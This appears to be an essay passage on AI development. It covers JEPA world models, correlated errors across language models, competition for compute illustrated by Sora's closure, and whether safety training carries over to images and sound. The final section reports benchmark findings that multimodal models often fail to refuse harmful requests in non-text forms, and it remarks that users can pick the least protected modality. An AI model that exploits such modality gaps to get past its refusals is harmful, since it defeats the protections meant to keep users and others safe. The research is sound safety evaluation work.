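Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably the best-known critic of the dominant approach. In July 2026, he said he considers large language models a dead end because they lack a model of the world and so can't truly reason or plan (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which he introduced in 2022. Instead of tokens, noise or pixels, a JEPA predicts an abstract description of what comes next. An encoder E turns the current video frames x and the later frames y into vectors, and a second network P predicts the later vectors from the current ones and an action a, such as a movement of a robot's arm:

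L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable or irrelevant. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees a bouncing ball. The car needs to predict the ball's path but not its exact texture, whereas a model that predicts pixels has to use some of its capacity on the texture. To choose an action, a program can consider several possible actions and pick the one whose predicted vectors are closest to the goal's.

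The main difficulty is that the loss can reach zero without the network learning anything. This happens if the encoder turns every image into the same vector, because P can then always predict it. Researchers therefore need an extra rule, such as a penalty when vectors for different images are too similar.

This alternative has more in common with mainstream models than the dispute suggests. JEPAs usually contain transformers, so LeCun is mainly challenging what networks learn to predict. Tong and colleagues' unified models also predict vectors from a pretrained image encoder instead of raw pixels. But they still have to produce images and text, while a JEPA can discard any detail that doesn't help with prediction.

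Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised about $1 billion for its own world models, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI had about a dozen researchers at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would not have a product within months and predicted that every company would soon call its model a world model to attract investors. If he is right, investment in "world models" will overstate how much research differs from the dominant approach.

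The results are promising but early. In 2025, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, and it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in laboratories where it had not been trained. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from May 2026 as proof of the approach, but they came from researchers close to LeCun. This work doesn't show that JEPA can match language models at programming or mathematics, though it does show that a researcher who is already famous can get funding while rejecting the dominant approach.

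### Shared defects and correlated errors

Bommasani and colleagues called the growing reliance on a few base models homogenisation. They warned that a base model's defects can spread to the systems built on it. This is mainly a concern about reliability, because a model can keep improving while its remaining mistakes appear in all those systems at once.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A version of Meta's Llama with vision and a related text-only version chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is expected, because Meta left the language model's parameters unchanged when it added vision, but it shows how directly a multimodal model can inherit mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that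 both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

Two models can agree every time both are wrong and still rarely fail together. Suppose each gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, but they both miss only two of the same questions, giving the same wrong answer each time. At least one model is still right on 98 questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Here, that gives 2/18, or 11%.

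*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually gave it again on repeated attempts, so a user could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. But the sample is small, and at least one comparison wasn't statistically significant.

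Shared errors reduce the benefit of asking several models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If k forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average's error is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

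Averaging three forecasters' predictions reduces the variance by 53% when their correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% at the models' mean correlation of 0.77.

Some of this correlation may come from accurate forecasting rather than shared mistakes. Suppose two models correctly judge that an event has a 70% chance, and it doesn't happen. If error means the gap between forecast and outcome, both models have the same error even though neither made a mistake. Models that always judged the chances correctly would have perfectly correlated errors. The figure is still a good reason not to treat three models as three independent opinions.

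Models from different companies probably make the same mistakes because of similar training data and methods, or because the questions are badly written. Merging modalities can't explain these mistakes, but a shared network does create a more specific risk. If a base model misinterprets an instruction, the chatbot, voice assistant and robot built on it may all do the same.

The best reply is that a merged model may be more accurate. Suppose two independent models each get 10% of cases wrong, and a merged model gets 5% wrong. Switching to the merged model halves the errors for someone who uses only one model. But when one of the independent models checks the other, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. If the merged model does both jobs and repeats its mistakes, that figure rises to 5%. Merging therefore helps most users but weakens systems in which one model checks another.

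The harm can also depend on how many organisations use the same model. If every employer ranks applicants with one model, someone it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that the average quality of decisions can fall when many organisations adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. That result is for ranking, and it isn't clear how far it applies to other decisions.

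A fault in one base model is also easier to find and fix than separate faults in twenty specialised ones. Fishman and Hancox-Li compare this with open-source software, where many people can inspect the same code. But they mention Log4j, a widely used software package with a flaw, discovered in 2021, that put a huge number of systems at risk. A fix helps only the products whose developers install it.

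### One budget and one release date

Training a large shared model takes more money at once than improving a small specialised one, and the contributing teams have to be ready at the same time. If, for illustration, five teams each had an independent 90% chance of finishing by a given date, the chance that all five would finish is 59%. ChatGPT's voice mode is an example of this dependence. It stayed on a model from the GPT-4o era for two years while the text models improved. Such dependence mainly affects the pace of progress, particularly in whichever modality the company considers less urgent.

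Modalities also compete for chips, as the closure of OpenAI's video generator Sora illustrates. OpenAI released Sora 2 with its own app in September 2025. In March 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans To Launch Its Sora Video Tool in ChatGPT* carried a report that the company would soon build Sora into its chatbot. About two weeks later, OpenAI instead announced that it was closing Sora. The product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). A planned $1 billion investment by Disney also collapsed.

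Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI wanted the computing power for programming and business products based on its next model. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) says OpenAI also planned to merge its web browser, ChatGPT and its programming app Codex into a single desktop app. Merging these products doesn't require the models behind them to share a network.

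Sora's closure shows that text and video compete for the same chips even when they share no parameters. Because Sora was a separate model, its closure isn't evidence that merging networks leads companies to abandon modalities. Separation may have made the closure less final. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reported talks about access to Sora for a start-up co-founded by its former research lead. OpenAI would find it much harder to license video generation separately if it were part of the company's main model.

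Closing Sora probably slowed OpenAI's work on video products, but the effect on AI as a whole is harder to judge because OpenAI moved the chips to programming, where they may have sped up other research. According to an OpenAI statement in Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*, Sora's research team continued to work on simulating the physical world for robots. Google and xAI also kept developing video generators, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Progress in a modality continues after one company gives it up as long as competitors can afford to keep working on it.

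That condition depends on how many companies can afford to train such models. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that a general model concentrates power beyond what its size would suggest, because whoever controls it influences many areas of life at once. Reka, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, did train a unified model, Rho-1, from scratch, but a model of that size doesn't show that a small company could do the same at the frontier.

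Developers need less coordination if they merge only part of the network. A company can replace the part of Qwen3.5-Omni that speaks, or add an action expert to a vision-language model, without retraining everything. This keeps some of the benefits of sharing while letting teams work on different schedules.

### Does safety training carry over to images and sound?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, which are often text. If a model then learns to accept photographs and speech, it may understand harmful requests in those forms but fail to refuse them. This is a reliability problem, but a developer that finds it may also have to delay a release.

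*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tested safety training with two collections of text examples and two that combined text with images. The training helped much more when the test used the same kinds of input. After training on images and text, the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 still gave harmful answers to more than 20% of the harmful requests that combined images, sound and text. The test contained no attempts to trick the model.

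The researchers then converted a text collection and an image-and-text collection into four forms: text alone, text with images, text with sound, and all three together. Training on the same form used in the test worked slightly better than training on the original examples, but the improvement was still smallest when the model received all three at once. Adding modalities to the training data helped but didn't close the gap.

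Some protections do carry over from one modality to another. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard model, which checks content for harm and can run alongside another model. The researchers left text, images, video and sound out of its training one at a time, and found strong transfer to the missing modality in each case. Leaving out text also made the guard worse at judging harmful sentences read aloud, which suggests it had been applying what it learned from text to speech. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o reports that refusals learned in text largely carried over to speech.

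These results are compatible because recognising harmful content and refusing a request are different tasks. A model might represent a written threat and a spoken one in much the same way, yet have learned to refuse only the written one. Sun and colleagues largely closed a similar gap between typed and pictured mathematics problems with a little extra training. Such training may also close a gap in safeguards when the model already recognises the harm.

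Neither *Omni-SafetyBench* nor *OmniGuard* measures whether safeguards carry over to other modalities less well than capabilities do in the same model. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on a skill and a safeguard in text, then test both in images and sound. Even if the two carried over equally well, a weak modality would reduce the model's safety more than its usefulness. If the model handles speech badly, a user with an honest question can type it instead, but a user with harmful intentions can choose whichever modality is least protected.

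Models that accept more kinds of input also take more work to test. A model that takes text, images, sound and video can receive 15 combinations of inputs, compared with one for a text-only model. The results with MiniCPM-o 2.6 show that developers can't assume a combination is safe just because they have tested its parts. A guard model that works across modalities could reduce separate training, but developers would still have to test it on the combinations.
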